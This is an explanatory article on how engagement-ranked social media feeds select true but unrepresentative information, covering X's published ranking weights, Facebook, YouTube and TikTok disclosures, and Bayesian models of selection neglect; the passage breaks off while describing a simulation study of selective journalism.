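# How engagement-optimised recommender algorithms select the facts people see

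## Ranked feeds and representative evidence: the basic ideas

Most large social media platforms, including Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X (formerly Twitter), hold far more posts than anyone could read. They use recommenders, software that chooses and orders the items each user sees, usually putting first the items that user seems most likely to react to. The facts and claims people see on these platforms are therefore a selected sample, which can mislead even when every item in it is true.

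Suppose a doctor prescribes a patient a common medicine, and over the next week ten posts about it appear in the patient's feed. Each is an accurate account by someone the medicine harmed. Millions of other people took it that week without incident. Hardly any of them posted about it, because they had nothing to report, and none of those posts appear in the feed. The patient may well conclude that the medicine is dangerous, despite having read nothing false.

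In *Dissemination of Information on Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors on TikTok*, Quinn, Nichols and colleagues (2025) opened a new account, searched for "SSRI" (the abbreviation for a common class of antidepressants) and classified 99 of the videos that came up. Forty-two were negative, describing side effects, withdrawal or a drug that did not work. Sixteen were positive, and the rest mixed the two or mentioned neither. Medical professionals had made almost half of the videos, and the researchers found no significant difference in content between theirs and everyone else's. The sample is small, and it comes from a search, where the user's query limits the selection more than it does in a feed. The count also doesn't show whether the 42 to 16 split is a distortion, because that depends on how patients in general fare on these drugs.

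A large part of the public now gets news from the same platforms. *Social Media and News Fact Sheet* (Atske, 2026) reports that 59% of US adults surveyed by the Pew Research Center in August 2026 said they get news from social media at least sometimes, up from 53% a year earlier, and 26% said they do so often. The sites that most people regularly use for news are Facebook (40%) and YouTube (34%), while TikTok has grown from 3% in 2020 to 20%. *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (Reuters Institute, 2026), which covers 48 countries and territories, reports that 54% of respondents get news from social media and video networks, which puts these platforms ahead of both television (52%) and news organisations' own sites and apps (51%) for the first time. They are the main source of news for 30% of respondents and the only source for 12%, twice the share in 2020. These figures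 are self-reported, and much of what people see on the platforms comes from established news organisations. Still, the 12% have little other news to check their feeds against.

### How a feed selects

A recommender starts from a candidate pool, the items it could show a user at a given moment. On Facebook the pool has consisted mainly of posts from friends and followed pages, while on YouTube almost any video can enter it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, an essay by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, describes a fast, rough first pass that cuts the pool to a few hundred items. The recommender then estimates how likely the user is to react to each item, based on how similar users reacted to similar posts, and sorts the items by a score computed from those estimates.

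Engagement means any reaction to an item that the platform can measure, such as likes, replies, reposts, clicks and viewing time. Engagement-optimised ranking orders items mainly by how much the recommender predicts the user will engage with them. Platforms have a practical reason to do this, because they can tell immediately whether a user engaged with an item but have no comparable signal of whether the user came away better informed. Other rules adjust the order, for example to stop one prolific account from filling the screen.

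The order of posts matters because people stop scrolling before they reach the end. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds, so posts near the bottom usually went unseen.

Ranked feeds are usually compared with a chronological feed, which shows only what the accounts a user follows post or repost, newest first. In 2023 X let its users switch between the two kinds of feed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that the ranked feed added posts from accounts the user did not follow and moved other posts up or down. An experiment that switches people from one feed to the other therefore changes both the pool of posts and their order, and it is hard to tell afterwards which change caused any effect.

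Amplification is the extra exposure an item gets under a ranking, compared with a stated baseline. If a post gets 300 views under the current ranking, 100 under a chronological feed and 600 under last year's ranking, the current ranking has tripled its audience relative to the chronological feed and halved it relative to last year's ranking. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *Making Amplification Measurable*, point out that no baseline is neutral, since nobody can say how many people ought to see a given post. They recommend counting how often people saw an item, rather than its likes and shares, because users have little control over which posts appear but a good deal over what they click.

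Researchers also want to hold users' behaviour constant, which is much harder. If posts from one party get more views, the recommender may favour that party, or it may be responding to users who react more to that party's posts. Changing the ranking also changes how people behave. In some experiments users took three to six months to adapt, so measurements taken after two weeks and after a year can differ even if both are correct.

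### Representative of what?

An obvious objection to the patient's ten posts is that they are unrepresentative. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, show that statisticians have argued over that word since the 1890s. Some wanted a sample to be a miniature of the population, with every group in its right proportion. Others cared about the procedure and wanted each member of the population to have nearly the same chance of selection. A sample can meet the second standard and fail the first, because a fair draw will sometimes produce a lopsided sample. Proportion is the more useful idea for feeds, so a representative sample here is one in which each kind of item appears about as often as in the body it comes from. No sample can achieve this for every characteristic at once, as Chasalow and Levy explain, so the word means little unless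 we specify the body and the characteristic.

When people judge whether a feed is representative, they tend to compare it with events in the world, research findings, expert opinion or public opinion, often without saying which. A feed that matched events in the world would show harm from a medicine as often as that harm occurs.

Statins, which are widely prescribed to lower cholesterol, show how much the first two can differ. *Effect of statin therapy on muscle symptoms* (Reith, Baigent and colleagues, 2022) pooled 19 trials in which 123,940 patients took either a statin or a placebo without knowing which. Over a median of about four years, 27.1% of those on a statin reported muscle pain or weakness. Suppose a feed matched events perfectly, with one honest post from each of a hundred randomly chosen statin users in those trials. About 27 of the posts would mention muscle trouble, and most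 readers would blame the drug. But 26.6% of the patients on placebo reported the same symptoms. Reith and colleagues conclude that more than 90% of the muscle complaints among people taking a statin were not due to the drug. Readers need the comparison with the placebo group, which even a fair sample of personal reports from statin users does not contain.

Expert opinion usually follows research, though not always closely. Many patients would take product labels for the expert view, although labels are not a survey of experts. *Assessment of adverse effects attributed to statin therapy in product labels*, a 2026 analysis in *The Lancet*, used blinded trials to test 66 side effects listed on statin labels, beyond the known effects on muscles and diabetes, and found support for four. A feed that accurately repeated the labels would show users warnings about depression and disturbed sleep, though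 the trials did not support either as a side effect of statins.

Public opinion can be even further from the evidence than expert opinion is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the public distrusts statins but only one cardiologist in twenty does. A feed split evenly between the two views would reflect public opinion but greatly overstate distrust among cardiologists.

None of the four targets is right for every purpose. Someone who wants to know what the neighbours think needs to see public opinion, while someone deciding whether to take a pill is better off seeing the research. The choice matters most on contested questions, which are factual questions where the public disagrees and some evidence supports each side, though not necessarily equally. The risk of muscle pain from statins is one example. Studies of routine health records had suggested large risks, but blinded trials found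 a small one. Giving both sides equal space would also misrepresent this evidence.

### False posts, filter bubbles and owners

Three better-known complaints about social media sit close to this one, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

The most familiar is false content. A feed that perfectly represents its candidate pool can still contain falsehoods if the pool does. The patient's ten posts are instead true but misleading content, meaning accurate items that lead readers to a false general conclusion because of what is left out. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* contrasts a fabricated post about microchips in the COVID-19 vaccine with a factual article about a healthy young person who died after vaccination. Fact-checkers can flag the first but have nothing to correct in the second. Duncan Watts, a computational social scientist who studied such articles on Facebook,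 complains in Penn Today's *How unflagged, factual content drives vaccine hesitancy* (2024) that research on false information has almost entirely overlooked "the related danger of information that is merely biased".

A filter bubble is a feed in which people see only their own side. The evidence for filter bubbles is weak. Gauthier and colleagues cite several studies of Google's search engine and YouTube that found little sign of them, and the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024), in *Lecture II*, accepts that research has mostly not supported the idea. But he rejects the inference that if there are no filter bubbles, there is no problem. A feed could give each party half its space and fill both halves with the day's angriest posts. Its reader would constantly see the other side but come away with a poor idea of what most people on either side believe. Conversely, a user who follows only like-minded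 accounts will have a filter bubble even in a chronological feed, which doesn't rank posts by engagement.

An owner could deliberately bias a platform by ordering engineers to boost one party's posts, even if the platform ignored engagement. Ranking by engagement could also favour a party without any such order, because its posts draw more reactions. X is the usual example of suspected owner bias. Gauthier and colleagues found that its ranked feed promoted conservative content in 2023, after Elon Musk had bought the company. They also note that an earlier study had already found a tilt to the right in the ranked feed Twitter introduced in 2016, years before Musk arrived. These findings do not reveal anyone's intentions under either ownership, and a rightward tilt on the platform does not by itself prove that Musk caused it.

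### Every medium selects

A sceptic can accept all of this and ask what is new, since other sources also select what people see. Newspaper editors choose which stories to run, and friends pass on the story worth telling but don't mention the uneventful week. A chronological feed contains only the accounts a user has picked, and it over-represents whoever posts most often.

The record of professional editors supports the sceptic. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared causes of death in the United States with coverage in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Fox News. According to a summary by Media Cloud (2025), the archive behind the news data, heart disease, cancer and diabetes got only a fraction of the attention that went to more dramatic causes. News is supposed to favour the exceptional, and Acisu (2025), who documented the method, writes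 that the team never expected coverage to match deaths exactly.

So showing that a ranked feed selects items is not enough. Lazar makes the related point that platforms cannot avoid influencing what spreads, because any design will carry some messages further than others. It is more useful to ask which kinds of item a ranking favours, how strongly, and compared with what baseline. The strength can be expressed as a selection ratio: how many times likelier an item on one side of a question is to be shown than an item on the other. If a newspaper is twenty times likelier to run a story of harm than a story of no harm, and a feed is only five times likelier, the feed's reader sees the more representative sample. Engagement ranking does not necessarily produce a worse sample than an editor or a user's friends would.

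The contents of ranked feeds are harder to study than those of newspapers. Anyone can buy a newspaper and count its stories. But a feed is specific to one user at one moment, so outsiders first have to collect it from volunteers' screens or test accounts.

### Three claims

The worry about ranked feeds bundles together three claims, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

The first idea is that ranking changes what people see. Researchers test this mostly with audits, which use real users' feeds or test accounts to measure what a deployed recommender shows.

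The second claim is that people fail to correct for any change ranking makes to what they see. The patient could make this correction by reasoning that people who came to no harm seldom post, and discounting the ten reports accordingly. Psychologists and economists call the failure selection neglect, which means drawing conclusions from a selected sample as if it were a random one. A survey statistician who knows each item's chance of selection can correct an unrepresentative sample by weighting it. Users of a feed do not know those chances, so even a careful reader has to guess how much to discount.

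The third claim is that people's beliefs change as a result. They may not, even if the first two claims hold, because ten posts can matter little compared with a doctor's advice or a long-held opinion. To test this, experimenters give some people a different feed and survey them afterwards. Some experiments switch ranking on or off. Others use re-ranking, which changes the order or content of an existing feed by a new rule, often with a browser extension. Besides opinions on particular questions, many of these studies measure affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other. They usually report effects in standard deviations. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one person's score and the group's average. If scores follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.1 standard deviations would move someone from the exact middle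 of the group to a point above about 54% of it.

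## Platform code and documents: how a feed chooses posts

X is the only large social network that has published code for its recommender. It released a first version in March 2023, when it was still called Twitter. In January 2026 it released the code for a rebuilt system, and it has updated that code several times since. For Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, outsiders have to rely on the companies' own descriptions and on leaked documents.

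### From candidate pool to screen

In a document accompanying the May 2026 version of the code, X (2026) describes how it assembles its ranked feed, called For You. When a user opens the app, the recommender looks up which accounts the user follows and which posts the user recently liked, replied to or shared. It then collects candidate posts from two sources. Posts by followed accounts come from a store of recent posts. To find posts by other accounts, the recommender represents the user and each post as lists of numbers. It is trained to place a user's list close to those of posts the user is likely to engage with, and it selects the posts closest to the user. Past engagement therefore affects which posts become candidates, before any are ranked.

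The 2023 system drew about 1,500 posts into the pool, roughly half of them from followed accounts (Li and Gao, *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, 2026). The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, which traces one request through the August 2026 code, puts the newer pool at a few thousand.

Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts or with keywords the user has muted. After ranking, a second set of filters removes deleted posts, spam and violent content. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow face stricter rules, and 26 of the checks apply only to them. None of the filters in X's May document tests whether a claim is true.

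The recommender next makes its predictions. A transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots, reads the user's engagement history and estimates how likely that user is to react to each post in each of several ways. The May document lists 15 reactions, including liking, replying, reposting, clicking and pausing to look. Four of them are unwelcome: tapping "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. The recommender multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

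score = sum over all actions of (weight × predicted probability of that action)

The formula gives welcome reactions positive weights and unwelcome ones negative weights. Each weight applies to the predicted chance that a particular user will react that way. The chance that a user will report a post is usually tiny, so the weight for reports has to be large to make any difference. After X published a weight of −234 for reports and 0.5 for likes, a claim spread that one report cancels 468 likes. That claim wrongly applies the weights to the number of reports and likes a post has already received.

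The recommender then adjusts the summed scores. If an author has more than one candidate post, the first keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75% of their score, as do replies and reposts from accounts the user does follow. The recommender can also lift one little-seen post by a small account to around fifteenth place. It selects 50 posts and shows about 35, because the late filters remove some.

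X designed its transformer to score each post independently of the others in the pool, which keeps scores stable and lets the recommender reuse them for a few minutes. This matters a good deal for how representative the feed is, because a tenth story of harm from a medicine gets the same score whether or not the other nine are in the pool. A later step pushes down posts that closely resemble higher-scoring ones and might drop a few of the ten, but it compares posts only with each other and doesn't account for how often the medicine causes harm.

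### How X's weights have changed

When Twitter released its code in 2023, outsiders most wanted to see the weights. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* relayed an early reading in which a like was worth half a retweet (now a repost) and a reply was worth 27 retweets. The figure for replies still circulates, although the company soon revised the file. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the new values as 0.5 for a like, 1.0 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply.

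The January 2026 release replaced the prediction model. The earlier model used several thousand features of users, authors and posts, many of which engineers had designed by hand. X says it has removed all the hand-designed ones and that the transformer now learns from engagement histories alone. The 2023 formula already multiplied weights by predicted probabilities, so a researcher quoted in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) is mistaken in describing a change from counting actual likes and replies to predicting them. The January release no longer includes the list of weights, which X withheld "for security reasons".

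X published the weights after all on 13 August 2026, according to Antipov (2026) in the Russian report *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like"). Foreground Digital's *X published the real rules of reach* (2026) gives the full list. A like stayed at 0.5 and a repost at 1.0, while a reply fell from 13.5 to 5.0. Copying a post's link counts for 20. The negative weights are −43.2 for "not interested", −31.2 for a block and −58.8 for a mute.

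These weights only partly reflect what X values, because they also adjust for how common each action is, according to a comment in the file. A rare action gets a large weight partly because its predicted probability is always small. If users reply to posts a tenth as often as they like them, a reply weight ten times the like weight makes the two terms about equal on average.

By early December the August list was out of date. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an X user's AI-assisted reading of that month's release, puts a like at 0.708 and "not interested" at −55.72, after four increases since August. It doesn't give the ordinary reply weight, but this is probably still 5, because a reply to a post by someone with whom the user shares a mutual follow still counts for 20, which in August was the ordinary 5 plus a bonus of 15.

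### A worked example

Suppose two posts about the same medicine reach the ranking stage. Post A calmly summarises a review of the research. Post B describes one alarming case, accurately. The probabilities below are invented. For A, the recommender predicts a 0.10 chance that the user will like it, 0.02 for a repost and 0.005 for a reply. For B it predicts 0.06, 0.02 and 0.03. Leaving out all other reactions, the 2023 weights give

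A: (0.5 × 0.10) + (1.0 × 0.02) + (13.5 × 0.005) = 0.1375

B: (0.5 × 0.06) + (1.0 × 0.02) + (13.5 × 0.03) = 0.455

| Weights | Like | Repost | Reply | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, as revised | 0.5 | 1.0 | 13.5 | 0.1375 | 0.455 |
| August 2026 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 0.095 | 0.20 |
| December 2026 | 0.708 | 1.0 (assumed) | 5.0 (assumed) | 0.116 | 0.212 |

The cut in the reply weight reduces B's lead from more than three to one to about two to one. The reposts cancel out, so B scores higher whenever its extra replies outweigh A's extra likes, which happens when a reply is worth more than 1.6 likes. A reply was worth 27 likes in 2023 and ten in August 2026. The sum has no term for whether either post is accurate or whether the case in B is typical.

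Who wrote the posts can reverse the order. If the user and the person who posted A follow each other, the August reply weight is 20, which raises A's score to 0.17. If B comes from a stranger, its score drops by a quarter to 0.15. The research summary then ranks first, though its content has not changed.

The negative weights can do the same. At the August values, A would catch up if the user's probability of tapping "not interested" were about 1 in 400 higher for B than for A. This penalty limits posts that irritate people, but it works less well on posts that mislead them, since a reader whom B has frightened and convinced has little reason to dismiss it. An accurate post with unwelcome news may well draw more dismissals.

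Viewing time could favour either post. In August, each predicted second of viewing added 0.004 to a post's score. Taking the weights at face value, A would match the other post if the user were predicted to spend 26 seconds longer on it, which might happen if A were a long summary. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reports that X is developing models that better predict viewing time and whether people read a post to the end, with uncertain effects on feeds. The 2023 formula had no term for pausing over a post. Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute that year, approved of the omission, arguing that people can't help staring at things they would never choose to share.

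The example also assumes that the alarming post draws more replies, which won't always be true. Li and Gao compared tweets from the 2024 US election with the same total engagement. Replies made up 33.0% of engagement for tweets linking to low-credibility sources and 46.4% for those linking to high-credibility sources. A large reply weight may therefore help reliable sources in some cases. Their own objection, which they test in a simulation, is that adding the terms together lets a post that few people would reply to make up the difference with quick likes and reposts.

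X now treats some replies as a sign of manipulation. According to Mick, it labels posts that solicit replies, and X says a labelled post gets no credit for its predicted replies. The public code is missing one switch, so outsiders can't tell whether the rule is active. Without credit for predicted replies, post B would score lower than post A, but B doesn't ask anyone to reply, so the label might never apply to it.

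### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook had put a high value on replies years earlier. In January 2018 it announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", mainly conversations between friends and family, over passive reading and viewing. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result.

The point values became public in 2021 through internal documents disclosed by Frances Haugen, a former employee. Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that a like earned one point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without added text earned five, and a substantial comment or a reshare with text earned 30. Multipliers raised or lowered the points according to how close the people interacting were. If we ignore the multipliers and treat replies as substantial comments and reposts as plain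 reshares, post A scores 0.35 and post B scores 1.06. Post B's lead is about three to one, as it was under Twitter's 2023 weights.

In 2017 Facebook set the value of a reaction at five likes, for the angry face as well as the heart. Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus of the *Washington Post* traced how Facebook then changed the formula. It cut the angry reaction to four likes in 2018, to one and a half in 2020, and to zero that September. In spring 2020 it also removed a part of the formula that rewarded posts likely to set off long chains of reshares, but only for posts about health and civic matters. From 2021 it gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts more generally.

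Facebook no longer uses those point values and has not published their replacements. Meta, its parent company, describes a process much like X's. Facebook also now chooses from a wider pool of posts. Zuckerberg told investors in April 2024 that recommendations supplied about 30% of the posts in the Facebook feed, roughly double the share a couple of years earlier. In January 2025 Meta dropped its special treatment of political content and said it would rank political posts much like any others, using signals such as likes and views.

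### What YouTube and TikTok disclose

YouTube ranked videos largely by clicks until 2012, when it switched to viewing time because ranking by clicks rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. Cristos Goodrow, then its head of engineering for recommendations, said in 2021 that viewing time was also inadequate, since people sometimes regret what they watch. YouTube therefore asks some users to rate videos from one to five stars, and counts only the time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". Few users answer, so it trains a model to predict the ratings everyone else would have given.

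YouTube also adjusts its recommendations for quality. Human evaluators judge how authoritative each video in a sample is, based partly on the expertise and reputation of the speaker or channel. Models use those judgements to rate the remaining videos. YouTube uses the ratings to promote authoritative sources on subjects such as news and health, and to demote what it calls borderline content.

TikTok said in 2020 that its recommendations depend on users' interactions, details of the video such as captions and sounds, and, to a lesser extent, device and account settings. Watching a longer video to the end counts as a strong sign of interest. A leaked internal document, which Ben Smith described in the *New York Times* in 2021, contained a simplified formula of the same type as X's. It added up the predicted chances of a like, a comment and a play, plus the expected playing time, each multiplied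 by a value. According to the document, the aims were to keep users coming back and to increase the time they spend. TikTok also says that it breaks up runs of similar videos, a rare case of a platform managing the mix of items as well as each item. These include videos on subjects such as extreme dieting, which may be harmless one at a time but not in large numbers.

All these companies deny, with some grounds, that they optimise only for engagement. Zuckerberg said that showing fewer viral videos in late 2017 had cut time on Facebook by about 50 million hours a day. Nick Clegg, then a Meta executive, argued in 2021 that promoting angry or extreme material would be bad for business because advertisers don't want their ads beside it. X's heavy penalties for predicted mutes and reports also reduce the reach of posts that would otherwise score well.

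So these feeds don't rank by engagement alone. It is harder to say how much the other signals matter, because YouTube, TikTok and Facebook don't publish the weights they give them. A satisfaction survey records whether a user was glad to have watched something, but people can be glad to have watched a video that misled them. YouTube's authority ratings do bear on accuracy, but they would still let through a respected broadcaster's repeated true reports of a rare side effect, with no check on whether such reports outnumber the cases of harm.

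### What code can and cannot show

Published weights show what the ranking rewards, and outsiders could use them to see when X cut the value of a reply and by how much. Code without the weights reveals less. Twitter kept the 2023 weights in a separate file because it changed them so often, and Narayanan points out that the company could have published them without releasing any code.

The weights in the code don't directly determine how many people see a post. The 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by between two and four. Narayanan warns that this doesn't mean two to four times the audience, because a higher score changes who sees a post, their reactions change later predictions, and the effect differs from post to post.

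The predictions come from a trained model, whose behaviour depends mostly on its data. Narayanan notes that two algorithms trained on the same records of user behaviour will usually act more alike than one algorithm trained on two different sets of records. Twitter withheld both the models and the data in 2023 to protect users' privacy. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* argues that any political bias in the new system would sit inside the trained model, where reading the source code cannot reveal it. A model could favour one party without any explicit rule in the code, because it had learned from past reactions that the party's posts get more replies.

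Engadget's researchers made similar complaints about the January 2026 release, which came without weights, training data or a trained model. X has since addressed some of these complaints. In May it added a small pre-trained version of its model that anyone can run. In August, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, X's Keith Coleman said that outsiders could run the ranker and scorer, and X began letting frequent posters download a record of any labels on their accounts.

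But X does not rank posts with a small model, and outsiders cannot confirm that the public code matches what runs on the company's servers. PPC Land (2026) reports that X's documentation called the January code "representative" of the internal model apart from changes for scale. Outsiders also lack the user histories that the live model takes as input. The worked example uses real weights for 2023 and August 2026, but its probabilities had to be invented. Whether a given user's feed would put the alarming case above the research summary depends on the real probabilities and on which other posts were in the pool that day.

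## Theory: what a selected sample does to a reader's conclusion

Even without the real probabilities, we can calculate how far a given tilt in a feed would mislead its reader. The calculation needs p, the share of the evidence that points to harm, and r, the selection ratio in favour of findings of harm.

### The selection formula

Suppose researchers have produced N sound findings about a medicine. Of these, pN point to harm and (1 − p)N do not. If each finding of no harm has a probability s of appearing in the feed, each finding of harm has a probability rs. On average, then, the reader sees rs × pN findings of harm and s × (1 − p)N findings of no harm. Both numbers contain s and N, which cancel when we divide the findings of harm by the total:

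share of the feed that points to harm = rp / (rp + 1 − p)

The result is simpler in terms of odds, the ratio of findings for harm to findings against:

odds in the feed = r × odds in the evidence

If 40 of 100 findings point to harm and r = 3, the odds that a finding points to harm are 40 to 60, or 2 to 3, in the evidence and three times that, or 2 to 1, in the feed. Two thirds of the feed therefore points to harm, although most of the evidence does not. For example, if each finding of harm had a 1 in 4 chance of appearing and each of the others had a 1 in 12 chance, the reader would see about ten of the 40 and five of the 60.

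The formula is the two-category case of a more general rule that how often people see something is proportional to how common it is multiplied by its chance of reaching them. *Selection Neglect and Political Beliefs* (Brundage, Little and You, 2024) applies this rule to many kinds of political misperception. When selection happens in several stages, the ratios multiply. If people who came to harm are ten times as likely to post as people who did not, and ranking makes their posts three times as likely to appear, the overall ratio is 30. If ranking instead favoured posts from unharmed people by three to one, the overall ratio would be 3.3. Ranking can therefore make a sample more representative than the pool of posts it came from, and comparing a ranked feed with an unranked one measures only the selection that ranking adds.

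### One feed, two readers

Suppose the reader doesn't know p and starts at even odds between two hypotheses, that 60% of findings point to harm and that 40% do. The true share is 40%. The reader sees 15 items, ten of which point to harm. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, multiplies the starting odds by how many times as likely each item is under one hypothesis as under the other.

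A reader who treats the feed as a random sample will count each finding of harm as 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely under the 60% hypothesis, and each finding of no harm as 1.5 times as likely under the 40% hypothesis. The five findings of no harm cancel five of the findings of harm, and the remaining five findings of harm multiply the odds by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. Odds of 7.6 to 1 are a probability of 88%, so the reader is fairly confident in the false hypothesis.

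A reader who knows that r = 3 will expect mostly findings of harm under either hypothesis. Under the 60% hypothesis, the odds of harm in the feed should be 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 to 1, or 82% of items. Under the 40% hypothesis, the share should be 67%. A finding of harm is therefore only 1.227 times as likely under the 60% hypothesis as under the 40% hypothesis, while a finding of no harm is 0.545 times as likely. The 15 items multiply the odds by 1.227¹⁰ × 0.545⁵, or about 0.374, which gives the 60% hypothesis a probability of 27%.

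A random sample of 15 findings would typically contain six of harm and nine of no harm. The three extra findings of no harm would multiply the odds by 1/1.5³, or 0.296, and leave the reader with a probability of 23%. In this case, then, knowing the exact selection ratio makes up for nearly all the damage from selection.

The difference between the readers grows as they read more. The table shows the probability each reader would assign to the false hypothesis if the proportions stayed the same.

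| Items seen | Reader who ignores selection | Reader who corrects for r = 3 | Reader of a random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 88% | 27% | 23% |
| 30 | 98.3% | 12% | 8% |
| 60 | 99.97% | 2% | 0.8% |

As readers who don't correct for the selection scroll more, they become more confident but no more accurate. Survey researchers call the same problem the Big Data Paradox, which Meng (2018), in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*, sums up as "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". Using data on support for Donald Trump, Meng calculated that 2.3 million self-selected answers would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400, because of a very small correlation between how people voted and whether they reported their vote.

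In practice, too, a larger survey can be less accurate than a smaller one. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys of how many Indian adults had received a first COVID-19 vaccine dose in 2021. The larger, with typically 25,000 respondents, had an average error of 37%, against 14% for a designed survey of about 2,700. Ordinary margins of error don't reveal this problem because they leave out bias and count only random error, which shrinks as the sample grows.

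The one exception is a reader who reads all 100 findings, who has a perfect sample whatever order they come in. The blog post *Unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) makes the same point about a survey that reaches 99% of a population. But on most subjects, a feed shows only a small part of what exists.

### What a careful reader can and cannot correct

A reader who knows that r = 3 can reweight the sample as a survey statistician would, by counting each finding of no harm three times. Ten findings of harm and five of no harm then count as 10 and 15, so the share that found harm is 40%, which is the true share.

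But the feed doesn't reveal r, and each of the following combinations produces a feed in which two thirds of items point to harm.

| Selection ratio r | Share of the evidence that points to harm |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% |
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 6 | 25% |
| 18 | 10% |

A feed looks the same when 60% of findings point to harm and r = 4/3 as it does when 40% point to harm and r = 3. The reader cannot tell which is true by scrolling further. They need information from outside the feed, such as an audit that measures r or a systematic review that counts all the findings.

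A rough guess at r is of limited help. A reader of the 15 items who assumes that r = 1.5 ends up 70% confident in the false hypothesis, and would grow more confident with further reading. One who assumes that r = 2 ends up at 51% and has learned almost nothing. Assuming too high a value can also mislead. If 60% of findings pointed to harm, 82% of the items in a feed with r = 3 would do so. A reader who assumed that r = 6 would expect 90% if the true share were 60% and 80% if it were 40%, and would wrongly settle on 40% because 82% is closer to 80%.

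Readers can also be unsure how the facts were selected. Suppose a reader thinks the feed is equally likely to be a random sample or to have r = 3. Applying Bayes' rule to all four combinations of hypothesis and ratio gives a 53% probability to the false hypothesis. This reader has considered selection but still gives the false hypothesis a much higher probability than the 27% given by the reader who knew the ratio. Brundage and colleagues call this selection uncertainty and warn that researchers can easily mistake it for selection neglect. If people's beliefs move after they see a slanted source, they may have missed the slant, or they may have noticed it and misjudged its size.

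*Learning from Shared News* (Bowen, Dmitriev and Galperti, 2022) presents a mathematical model in which a small misjudgement is enough to cause large errors. In the model, people try to learn which of two answers is true. Each piece of news is more likely than not to point to the right answer, but some friends share only news that favours one side. Everyone knows which friends do this and updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Their one mistake is to underestimate how often friends receive news, so they too readily assume that a silent friend received none.

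Without that mistake, selective sharing causes no systematic error. If people make it even slightly, the outcome depends on how informative the news is. A long run of news leads them to the truth if it is informative enough, but otherwise makes them certain of whichever answer most of their one-sided friends favour, even if it is false. So in this model a lot of weak evidence is more dangerous than a little. Bowen and colleagues find that misunderstanding how a news feed selects posts can have similar effects.

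Readers cannot correct for selection by giving one side more weight if that side never appears. The feed contains only findings of harm whether they make up 10% or 90% of the evidence, so a reader who understood this would stay at 50%. The only remaining clue would be the number of items. Someone who knew that there were 100 findings, and that the feed had shown every finding of harm, could infer from 40 reports that 60 findings on the other side were missing. Users of a feed seldom know either fact.

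Correction becomes weak long before that point. With r = 20, a feed of 15 items would contain about 14 findings of harm and one of no harm. Even a reader who knew the ratio exactly would move only from 50% to 45%, because the feed would look much the same under both hypotheses.

### Direction, extremity and repetition

In these examples, the selection depends only on a finding's direction. Brundage and colleagues call this the squeaky wheel effect. Some kinds of people or events are more visible to everyone, and readers who don't correct for it get the average wrong. They also describe homophily, in which people see more of whatever resembles them. In a feed, that would mean a different r for each user.

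A feed that selects for extremity favours unusual cases in either direction. It might show miraculous recoveries and terrible reactions but leave out the many patients for whom a medicine worked moderately well. If the two extremes balance, the reader may get the average about right but will think that patients' experiences vary far more than they do.

Repetition can produce the same feed as selection by direction, but it needs a different correction. Suppose a feed covers ten findings, four of harm and six of no harm, as in the evidence. Each finding of harm appears in three posts and each of the others in one, so 12 of the 18 posts the reader sees, or two thirds, point to harm. A reader who counts every post as a separate finding would put the probability that most findings point to harm at 92%, compared with 31% for a reader who counts each finding once. Counting each finding once doesn't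 require knowing r, but it is hard to do when a dozen accounts describe one study in their own words. Economists call the failure to do it correlation neglect.

Some misleading selections don't fit the formula because no item in them is on the wrong side. *Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) discusses Coca-Cola's promotion of research on exercise and obesity. The research could be accurate and of high quality, but people who learn from it that inactivity explains part of the rise in obesity can reasonably conclude that sugary drinks explain less of it. A feed full of sound studies on exercise could have the same effect by accident, and a count of studies for and against sugary drinks would not detect it. An imbalance between subjects is harder to measure than a split for and against one claim.

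### Journalists who report only true events

In *The Best Paper You'll Read Today*, Mohseni, O'Connor and Weatherall (2023) used computer simulations to study how selective journalism affects otherwise ideal learners. Each event in the model has a size, such as the severity of a hurricane season, drawn from a bell curve. Society regards one value, set at zero, as normal, but the true average may be higher. A journalist sees each event and decides what to report. Simulated readers start with a belief about the average and spread of event sizes, then update it by Bayes' rule as if the reports were an unselected sample. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations of 1,000 reports each for every combination of settings.

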